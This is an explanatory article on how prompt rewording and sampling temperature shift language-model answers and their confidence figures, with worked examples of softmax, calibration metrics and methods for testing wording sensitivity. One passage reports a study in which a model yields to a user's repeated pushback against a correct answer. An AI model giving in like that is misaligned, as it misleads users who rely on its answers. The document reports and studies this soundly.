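# How prompt wording and temperature change language model answers and reported confidence

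## How a prompt becomes an answer and a confidence figure

A large language model generates text one piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it computes from the prompt (the text the user supplies) and everything it has generated so far. Rewording a question can change the model's answer, which researchers call wording sensitivity, prompt sensitivity or brittleness. The answer can also change when the wording stays the same but the user changes the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each piece. In both cases, the confidence figure that comes with the answer may change too, or it may stay high even though the answer is different.

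In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) reworded 200 multiple-choice medical exam questions, for example by replacing clinical terms with lay language, and had a clinician check that the meaning stayed the same. One of the models they tested was Mistral 7B, a small model that anyone can download. On the 100 questions from the harder of their two sources, an average of 15% of the rewordings changed the option it picked. For 27 of those questions, at least one rewording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Its confidence on the original wordings averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, although only 38% of its answers were right. Rewording a question changed that confidence by just 0.08 on average, so the confidence alone would have given little warning that an answer was wrong or had changed.

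That figure is a probability read from inside the model, but the confidence a model writes out on request can be just as unresponsive. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) varied only the instruction before each question ("answer the question", "provide an answer for the question" and so on). Depending on the question set, 12% to 36% of the instruction wordings led to an answer that differed in meaning from the default one. In a separate test, they sampled ten answers per question. Where those answers differed in meaning, the models' stated confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.08, after allowing for the ordinary variation between answers that mean the same.

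More recent models show something similar when a user disputes their answers. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tests models on spatial and physical reasoning about images, with a user repeating the same assertion three times against a correct answer. GPT-5.6 Luna gave in to the user at an adjusted rate of 61 percentage points, and its stated confidence changed by 0.033. Because the test uses pushback rather than rewording, it provides evidence about the confidence figure but little evidence about wording sensitivity.

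### From tokens to an answer

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and has no meaning by itself. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and temperature enters at this point:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

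Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only three tokens, with raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1.

| Temperature | Token with score 2.0 | Token with score 1.0 | Token with score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

The relative probability of two tokens depends on the gap between their scores, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a token that scores one point higher than another is e times, or about 2.7 times, as probable. At 0.5, the division doubles the gap and the ratio rises to 7.4. At 2, it halves the gap and the ratio falls to 1.6. Low temperatures therefore concentrate probability on the highest-scoring token, and high temperatures spread it towards less likely ones.

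The order of the tokens is the same in every row because dividing all the scores by the same positive number cannot change their ranking. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software normally treats that setting as an instruction to take the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding. At any other setting, the software draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so identical prompts can produce different answers. This variation is called sampling noise.

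Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing. In top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, the software adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total reaches a threshold p. It then discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of those it kept. With the probabilities above for a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 0.80, the first two tokens remain (0.66 + 0.24 = 0.90) and their probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27. With a threshold of 0.95, all three remain. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading token already has a probability of 0.86, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps only that token and gives the same result as greedy decoding. Because the two settings interact, a test report that gives only one of them is incomplete. For example, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ran greedy decoding and then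 all four combinations of temperatures 0.2 and 0.7 with thresholds 0.80 and 0.95.

Temperature never reorders the tokens at a given step, but it can change which complete answer is most probable. This is because an answer usually takes many steps, and each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores. For example, a model might have to name a city. At a temperature of 1, its first token is "New" with probability 0.6 or "Boston" with probability 0.4. After "New" comes "York" with probability 0.55 or "Orleans" with probability 0.45. The complete answers then have probabilities of 0.40 for Boston, 0.33 for New York and 0.27 for New Orleans. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.31 for Boston, 0.41 for New York and 0.28 for New Orleans, so New York is now the most probable answer, although the order of the tokens at each step is the same. Greedy decoding also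 gives New York, because it picks "New" without taking into account that the probability of "New" is then split between two cities. Greedy decoding therefore does not always return the model's most probable answer overall. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning first have hundreds of steps at which one unlikely token can change the text that follows.

Researchers choose a temperature to suit the purpose of the experiment. Xia and colleagues used greedy decoding to compare instruction wordings, so that chance could not account for a changed answer, and a temperature of 0.7 when they wanted varied answers to one prompt. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used 0.1 to keep long reasoning on topic and 1.0 to make repeated answers more varied. Alkaeed and colleagues read the probabilities of the five option letters directly, without sampling. Rewording a prompt changes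 the raw scores before temperature is applied, so unlike temperature, it can change how tokens rank at a single step.

### Where the confidence figure comes from

Three different numbers are called confidence. The easiest to get is stated confidence (also called verbalized confidence), which the model writes in words or figures when asked. A typical request, from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), follows the answer as a separate call to the model and opens, "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100". It then defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. A script extracts the integer and divides it by 100. The model generates this number token by token, as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ties it to a probability. Podolak and Verma note that researchers disagree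 on what the number represents. They cite earlier work in which a model gave one answer at 100% confidence and then, on a second try at the same question, a different answer at 95%, figures that cannot both be right.

Token probability comes from the softmax. For multiple-choice questions, Alkaeed and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to E, rescaled them to add up to one, and used the largest. Longer answers need a rule for combining the probabilities of several tokens. Multiplying them penalises length, so many researchers use an average instead. The sequence likelihood in *Not One Belief* (2026) is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, calculated as the exponential of their mean log-probability. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a sequence likelihood of 0.60. In a hybrid method called P(True), researchers show the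 model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True".

The remaining option is to ask the same question several times at a temperature above zero and compare the answers. The agreement rate is the share of answers that have the same meaning. In an example from Podolak and Verma, a model asked where Charles Babbage was born answers Cambridge five times and London twice, so the agreement rate for Cambridge is 5/7, or 0.71. A related measure, semantic entropy, measures how the answers are spread across different meanings. It is zero when all the answers agree and 0.86 bits in this example, close to the 1 bit of an even split between two answers. Babbage was most likely born in London, so the majority answer here is wrong.

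Agreement measures consistency, so even unanimous answers can be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared answers from a DeepSeek model and a Sonnet model with three further generations per answer. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine audited errors and two of Sonnet's eight, though these counts are small.

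Which confidence figures people can obtain depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can type a prompt can ask for a stated confidence. They can also compute an agreement rate, but this takes more tokens. Podolak and Verma used about fourteen times as many tokens for ten short answers per question as for one answer with a stated confidence. A person or program must then decide which answers mean the same, and Podolak and Verma used a second language model, an LLM judge, for this. Only people who run the model themselves have full access to token probabilities. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) assumed that users of closed commercial models normally see neither raw scores nor token probabilities. Some providers release part of this information. For GPT-4o, Xia and colleagues could get only the top 20 token scores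 at each step, and could run five of their ten confidence methods.

The figures can disagree. Xia and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, is asked which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The right answer is concave.

| Sampled answer | Sequence likelihood | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (wrong) | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Concave lens (right) | 0.59 | 0.00 |
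| Concave (right) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

In this example, stated confidence is exactly backwards. Sequence likelihood measures the probability of a particular string of tokens, so it gives the two right answers different scores even though they mean the same thing. This is one question out of thousands, picked for illustration, but readers still can't interpret a report that a model was "90% confident" unless they know which of these measures the figure refers to.

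### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence should be correct. They discriminate well if correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Confidence figures can be calibrated without discriminating well, and vice versa.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

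ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N the number overall. Take ten answers, all at 90% confidence, of which seven are right. There is one bin, and the error is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared distance between each confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

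For the same ten answers, each of the seven right ones contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the three wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Dividing the total of 2.50 by ten gives a score of 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one averages 0.5. When all ten answers have 90% confidence, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5.

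The same ten answers could come with different confidence figures. The model could report 70% on every answer, or it could report 90% on seven answers, six of them right, and 20% on the other three, one of them right.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on seven, 20% on three | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

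The model that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of its answers are right. But its confidence figure doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. The model in the last row has a larger calibration error, but a reader who checked only its three low-confidence answers would catch two of its three mistakes.

Xia and colleagues made the same argument with a simulation of 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. A confidence estimate fixed at 0.5, the average accuracy, had an expected calibration error of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. The Brier score does penalise such an estimate, but the penalty is visible only by comparison. Always reporting the average accuracy a gives a Brier score of a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and 0.21 at 70%. A confidence figure must score below this baseline to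 be more informative than the model's average accuracy alone.

Ten answers are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few to judge a model. If seven of the ten are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 35% to 93%. The expected calibration error also depends on how the tester draws the bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel out, so it is best to report it with the other two measures. A high calibration error is often the easier fault to fix, since temperature scaling (fitting one number on labelled answers after training) can lower inflated probabilities without changing which answer the model chooses.

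Published AUROC figures vary widely. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B on 270 questions without letting it reason before answering. Its stated confidence scored 0.56, barely better than chance, while semantic entropy scored 0.88. Agreement scored lower than that for the DeepSeek and Sonnet models with three further generations each, at 0.765 and 0.790, and was the weakest of the signals compared.

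A confidence estimator can score well on AUROC even if it ignores the answer. One estimator in the simulation by Xia and colleagues used only the difficulty of each question. It scored 0.83 on AUROC, with a calibration error of 0.01, by giving easy questions high confidence and hard ones low confidence. It would assign the same confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question, which is the failure that matters most when rewording changes an answer.

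Real stated confidence is close to this. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares the confidence that models state for a correct reference answer and for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, models gave the correct answer 0.056 more confidence. They gave it more confidence in 32% of the pairs, exactly the same in 46%, and less in 22%. If each tie counts as half a win, the correct answer wins 55% of the time.

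## Why a reworded prompt can change the answer

### From changed words to changed scores

Rewording a question changes the sequence of tokens the model receives. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and each layer of the model updates the list at every position using the text up to that point. The list at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model computes the raw scores for the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt. Rewording therefore changes the hidden states and the scores for the candidate answers. Training can make the scores for two equivalent prompts similar, but the model's design does not guarantee that they will be equal.

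Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimated how far an answer's probability moves when the wording changes. They used a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near one point:

log P(y | h₁) − log P(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log P(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

Here y is the answer token, and h₀ and h₁ are the hidden states of the original and reworded prompts at the same layer. Each entry of the gradient, ∇log P(y | h₀), is the rate at which the answer's log probability changes as the matching number in the hidden state increases. Multiplying each entry by the matching difference between the two hidden states and adding the results gives the approximate change in log probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can't be larger than the length of the gradient times the distance between the hidden states.

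Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers and the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A rewording that moves the hidden state by (3, 4), a distance of 5, raises the log probability by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5, the most the limit allows. A rewording that moves it by (4, −3), also a distance of 5, changes the log probability by 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. A large distance between two prompts therefore allows a large change in the answer's probability but doesn't guarantee one.

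Liu and Chu measured these distances in eleven small open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 series. They put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates, such as "Please answer the following question" and "Could you provide a response to the following question". In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. The gradient shrank in later layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still tended to rise in all eleven models.

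They contrast this with an image classifier, in which pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. The two results are not fully comparable, because for the image classifier they first scaled every list of numbers to a length of one, which caps the distance between two lists at 2. A distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled lists, and some of the growth may reflect larger numbers in later layers.

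Liu and Chu got stronger evidence by intervening on the model. They ran one prompt through it, replaced the hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the remaining layers run. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer differed between two equivalent prompts by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the hidden state halfway through the model cut the difference to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through cut it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The same pattern held in all eleven models. This shows that wording affects the answer through the hidden states, but it doesn't explain why training leaves the hidden states of equivalent prompts so far apart.

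Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, because a typo can break a familiar word into unusual pieces, while a paraphrase leaves most of the tokens unchanged. In nine of the eleven models, the template accounted for more of the variation in the next token's raw score than the question did. This variation doesn't necessarily affect the options' probabilities, which stay the same if a template raises all their scores equally.

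The straight-line approximation is accurate only when two prompts are close together, and Liu and Chu did not calculate the higher-order terms that matter more when the prompts are far apart. Their analysis covers only the next token, so it doesn't describe how a small difference grows over a long answer. The largest model they tested has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have.

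### Why reversals gather near a tie

A change in probability changes the answer only if another candidate becomes the most probable. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding to choose between two options, A and B. The probability of A is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is A's raw score minus B's. The table shows the effect of a rewording that reduces m by 0.5.

| A's lead before | Probability of A before | A's lead after | Probability of A after | Answer after |
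|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.57 | −0.2 | 0.45 | B, at 0.55 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 | A |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 3.5 | 0.97 | A |

The same shift reverses the answer in the first row and has little visible effect in the last. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an answer can reverse only if the original margin was no larger than the change in the leading answer's score plus the largest change in any other answer's score. The proof is written for image classifiers but does not depend on how the classifier works, so it also applies to a language model choosing from fixed options. If rewording shifts the scores by similar amounts on most questions, reversals should occur mostly on questions where the top two scores were already close.

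In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) edited 3,360 French questions by removing apostrophes or accents or adding typing errors. For each of six Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, they sorted the questions the model had originally answered correctly into four groups by the gap in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, answers turned wrong most often in the group with the smallest gaps. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points even with the heavier edits, so it gave little indication of how much more often answers turned wrong when the gap was small.

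The pattern also appears in newer systems. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) studied language models that return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They rewrote tables without changing their content, for example by shuffling the columns or turning rows into sentences. Across four such models, 32% to 40% of row classifications changed under at least one rewrite, compared with only 0.9% to 3.1% of the quarter with the highest probability. Accuracy changed much less than individual answers did, because borderline answers were right about as often as they were wrong.

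A large enough shift changes the answer even when the margin is wide. One of the four models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, favoured whichever option came first. When Zhang and colleagues reversed or renamed the options, 14% of the model's classifications with a probability of at least 0.8 changed. At that probability the leading option is ahead by at least 1.4 in log probability, so the edit must have shifted the gap by more than that. The margin is harder to estimate for ordinary language models. When Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by drawing ten answers, rewrites changed 27% of the row classifications in Llama 3.3 70B's most confident quarter, compared with 2.6% in Qwen3.8-27B's.

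Shifts can also follow a regular pattern. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without an unrelated passage of text. This adds text rather than rewording the prompt, but it let them measure the shift precisely. When LLaVA-1.5-7B was asked whether an object was in the picture, its margin with the added text was close to 0.55 times its original margin minus 1.05, where a positive margin means "yes". A "yes" with a margin of 1.5 therefore became a narrow "no", while one with a margin of 4 remained a "yes". The extra text could reverse a "yes" with an original margin of up to about 1.9 (1.05 / 0.55), which corresponds to a probability of 0.87.

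Wang and colleagues explain the pattern through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. Attention weights must add up to one, so the new tokens reduce the weight on the original ones. This shrinks the original margin, and the new tokens also shift it in one direction. Like Liu and Chu's analysis, the explanation is a first-order approximation.

### The role of training data

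The margin helps to predict which answers a rewording might change, but not which wording will favour the right answer. Models may do better with wordings that resemble their training text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for this using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models learned mainly by predicting the next word in internet text, which gives them more practice with common text than with rare text and favours common outputs when they are uncertain. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that the probability of the text would affect accuracy even on tasks where a simple rule determines the answer.

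The results supported the prediction more strongly for outputs than for inputs. GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it encoded sentences instead, its accuracy was 21% for probable inputs and 11% for improbable ones. On three other tasks, including reversing the order of words, the probability of the input made no statistically significant difference. Rewording a question changes the input, so the weaker effect is the more relevant one here.

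McCoy and colleagues also varied the wording directly. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits, but only 17% of the time when they were written in words with alternating capitals ("tWo HuNdReD"). It was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 when the prompt mentioned that this converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, which is the formula's usual use. But accuracy also rose when the prompt began, "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input." That sentence adds no useful information, and familiarity doesn't obviously explain why it helped.

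Those models are now several generations old. A follow-up by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better than those earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the examples and tasks were probable.

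In a more direct test, *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) compared common and rare wordings of the same school maths problems. Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the problems in both more common and rarer words, then kept the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common wording and 63.6% in rare wording. The gap was also about eight points for both GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. However, Lu and colleagues estimated word frequency from public word counts because they had no access to the models' training data. They also asked for "simpler" words in one version and "more complex" words in the other, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of familiarity from that of simplicity.

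Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for the same dependence inside the models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a statement was true, and they also used P(True), which asks the model itself. On simple statements in their original wording, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then added typos or punctuation, or rearranged the sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unfamiliar the altered statements were using perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to a text. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity closely tracked how often similar word sequences occurred in that data.

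As perplexity rose, the methods became worse at separating true statements from false ones. This happened across ten models from four families, although the rate varied widely, and the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, had the steepest decline with one type of probe. Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements, so using old probes on unfamiliar input does not fully explain the decline. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly in their normal form, so a correct answer on a standard test does not show that the underlying signal will remain reliable when the wording changes.

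Two of the study's results don't fit a simple explanation based on familiarity. Translating the statements into French or Spanish weakened the internal signal of truth without measurably raising perplexity. Topics whose questions had low perplexity were not consistently more robust, so more training text on a topic may not help. The study also measured internal signals rather than changed answers, and its edits were more artificial than most users' paraphrases. The results make the training-data explanation more plausible but don't show how many answer reversals it accounts for.

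### When a changed answer is correct

Sometimes the answer changes because the new wording asks a different question, and then none of these causes applies. "What is the biggest US state?" could mean Alaska, by area, or California, by population. If a user rewrites the question as "Which US state has the most people?", a model that switches from Alaska to California is correct. Small edits can also change the right answer. Adding "not" to a true statement makes it false, and reordering the rows of a table can change whether a claim about the "first" entry is true. Zhang and colleagues excluded claims that depend on row order when they counted reversals caused by rewriting tables.

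An incomplete prompt causes a related problem. If a prompt shows a film review followed by "Sentiment:" but doesn't list the permitted labels, a model could sensibly reply "Mostly favourable", which a script that searches for "positive" would mark as a failure. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts like this with full instructions, using six models and three classification tasks. Full instructions gave higher accuracy and less variation between wordings, so some of the measured sensitivity comes from prompts that left the task unclear.

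In at least one test, however, most reversals happened without a real change of meaning. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) studies a model that answers questions about medical images. Paraphrasing changed 114 of the model's 861 predictions, and only ten of those changes came from paraphrases that altered the clinical question or reversed its yes-or-no sense. Predictions changed more often when the model had spread its probability more evenly over the possible answers, as the margin argument predicts. Leaving out the faulty paraphrases hardly affected this relationship.

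A model can also fail to change its answer when it should. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models performed well even though their instructions were irrelevant or misleading. A tester can't treat stability as good in itself, because a model that keeps its answer after the question has changed is not reliable.

How often a rewording changes the question depends on who or what wrote it. Lu and colleagues had three people compare each original maths problem with its two machine-written versions, and kept the problem only if all three were sure the meaning was the same. They discarded 581 of 1,319 problems, or 44%. Some of those rewordings may have preserved the meaning, because one doubtful annotator was enough to exclude a problem. But without such a check, a tester could easily count correct answers to a changed question as model failures.

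## How to test whether rewording changes a model's answers

To measure sensitivity to wording, a tester takes questions with known answers and writes several versions of each that differ in wording, spelling or layout but ask the same thing. The model answers every version under identical settings, and the tester counts how often its answers differ in substance. A version that accidentally changes the question, or a scoring program that misreads a correct answer, can make a consistent model look sensitive to wording. An average score can hide sensitivity, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

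### Writing the variants

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts variants by the part of the prompt they change. The table follows this scheme but separates rewordings of the instruction from rewordings of the question. Developers usually write the instruction and can keep a wording that works, but users phrase their questions however they like.

| Type of variant | Example | How it could change the correct answer |
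|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Which numbr is gre ater than 7?" | It can damage a word, number or symbol that the answer depends on |
| Added characters | Five quotation marks before and after the prompt | Rarely, because the words stay the same |
| Added context | "You are an experienced nurse." | It can give a hint or call for a different kind of answer |
| Reworded instruction | "Choose the correct option" becomes "Select the best answer" | It can drop a permitted label or a format requirement |
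| Reworded question | "Which firm bought YouTube?" becomes "Which firm acquired YouTube?" | It can widen or narrow what the question asks |

A test report should also say how strong the edits were. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of getting a typo, and its padding adds five characters at each end of the prompt. A result at those settings doesn't show how one misspelled word would affect the model's answers.

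A test should also give separate results for each type of rewording, because different types can push accuracy in opposite directions. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models on questions about social bias and general knowledge. Across all rewordings of the bias questions, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 0.12% lower than with the original wording. But it was 1.9% higher when the text was more formal and 1.6% lower when synonyms replaced some of the words.

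Language models can write thousands of variants cheaply, and a tester can ask for one specific change, such as a more formal style. However, these variants may be easier for models to answer than what users type. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrases by GPT-4o did little harm to the performance of most models they tested. They suggest that models may cope well with paraphrases, or that GPT-4o may have standardised the language and made the questions easier. The second explanation would fit the evidence that models do better with familiar wording. Romanou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which paraphrased instructions written by people consistently lowered performance.

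Variants written by people, ideally taken from real user messages, are better evidence of how a model will behave in use. But they are slow to collect, and privacy rules often limit access to user messages. Chataigner and colleagues therefore turned published descriptions of how people vary their language into explicit rules for a model to follow when writing variants. They also left the models that wrote the variants out of the test, which is sensible because a model may do unusually well on its own phrasing. Another option is for a model to write most of the variants and people to write a smaller set for the same questions. If the human variants cause more reversals, the model's variants are probably too easy.

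Testers should choose the questions and variants before they see any answers. Choi (2025) built a set of multiple-choice questions by keeping the examples on which a judge model's confidence was inconsistent across paraphrases. This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, but the reversal rate is probably higher on such a set than on ordinary questions.

### Checking that the correct answer is unchanged

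Romanou and colleagues accept a variant if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is missing. This test is more useful than asking whether two texts are similar, because a very small edit can change the answer. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, had GPT-4o reword true mathematical theorems. Some rewordings wrongly turned a one-way statement into a two-way one. For example, a number that divides both b and c also divides b + c. Rewording this as "a number divides b + c if and only if it divides both b and c" makes it false, since 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Thomas and Thomas audited 15 paraphrases that varied connecting words such as "if" and found this error in 7 of them. A model that correctly called such a paraphrase false was wrong according to the answer key.

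Other kinds of edit produce far fewer faulty variants. Romanou and colleagues used an LLM judge to check 2,400 questions altered by adding typos, deleting minor words, or splitting or merging words. The judge flagged five as faulty, and on a smaller sample its verdicts matched those of expert annotators 94% of the time. The faults came from edits to important words or symbols, such as splitting the phrase "greater than" or deleting "of" from a description of a quantity. Anyone testing with mathematical or legal text should therefore check a larger share of the variants than someone testing with everyday questions.

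*When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a 2026 paper on how models make decisions, used a stricter check. Two judges assessed whether each rewrite kept the meaning and the constraints of the task, read as natural English, and changed the wording substantially. If either judge rejected a rewrite, it was excluded. The last requirement matters because almost any model would look consistent on a set of near-copies.

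Automatic filters are less reliable for some types of edit than for others. Chataigner and colleagues compared theirs with human judgments of 4,452 paraphrases. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when the filter accepted a change to a more formal style, but only 43% of the time when it accepted a change between active and passive voice. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra questions fell by nearly 12% after voice changes, one of the study's largest effects, but some of that fall may come from faulty paraphrases.

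Thomas and Thomas also used the models' answers to find faulty variants. They flagged a paraphrase if at least six of nine models answered the original correctly but got the paraphrase wrong. In MathCheck, a published set of maths questions, a similar rule for four models flagged a faulty paraphrase in 4 of 129 groups. Removing these moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth, because its answers had matched the faulty answer key and other models' answers had not.

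A good variant may expose a weakness that most models share, and deleting it would make them look steadier than they are. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* avoided this by never using the tested models' answers to select rewrites. A tester can still use the flags safely by having a person review the flagged variants and decide whether to keep them, without knowing which models failed.

If people check only a random sample of 100 variants and find no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. That is a small problem if the model reverses 30% of its answers, but a serious one if it reverses 4%.

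### Scoring meaning and format separately

The next step is to mark the answers right or wrong, which a simple program can easily get wrong. For instance, a program that looks for the first capital letter will read "Answer: C" as A. Rewording makes such errors more likely because it often changes the form of a model's answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the wording sensitivity in earlier studies came from scoring errors of this kind. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six question sets were multiple-choice and covered school-level science (ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond). The other three asked for written answers about stories (NarrativeQA), mathematics problems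 (MATH) and short facts (SimpleQA).

For each set, Hua and colleagues used 12 templates, with GPT-4o paraphrasing the original prompts. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the question. All the models used greedy decoding. The researchers then scored the results in two ways. The first was log-likelihood scoring, the conventional method for multiple-choice questions, in which a program picks the option the model gives the highest probability. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash acted as an LLM judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's written response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

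On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 templates was 0.28 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.005 with the judge. Hua and colleagues also measured whether the models kept the same ranking across templates, using Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of templates. The correlation is 1 if two templates rank the models identically and averages about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Among the four open models, the average correlation was 0.30 with log-likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

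One reason for the difference may be the wording of the templates. One template includes an instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". A program that compares the probabilities of the option letters immediately after that prompt does so at the position where a model following the instruction would write "I". The problem also affects older models. For Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

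An LLM judge is not always necessary. For MATH, the conventional program simplified each expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct answer. Its rankings were as stable as the judge's, with a correlation of 0.96 for both. A program that extracts the written answer may also be good enough for multiple-choice questions, depending on their difficulty. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program using fixed text patterns failed to find an answer in 0.1% of Llama 3 8B's responses on ARC-Challenge, but in 25% on GPQA.

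Format failures still matter when another program has to read the output. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, tested five small models on 150 requests, each with five variants. Some requests called for only a label or a single choice. After these were reworded, about 78% of the responses contained no permitted answer, and the models often wrote conversational prose instead. About 22% contained the correct label. These failures occurred even at temperature zero. Exact matching would count all the prose as wrong, even where a person could infer the answer from it.

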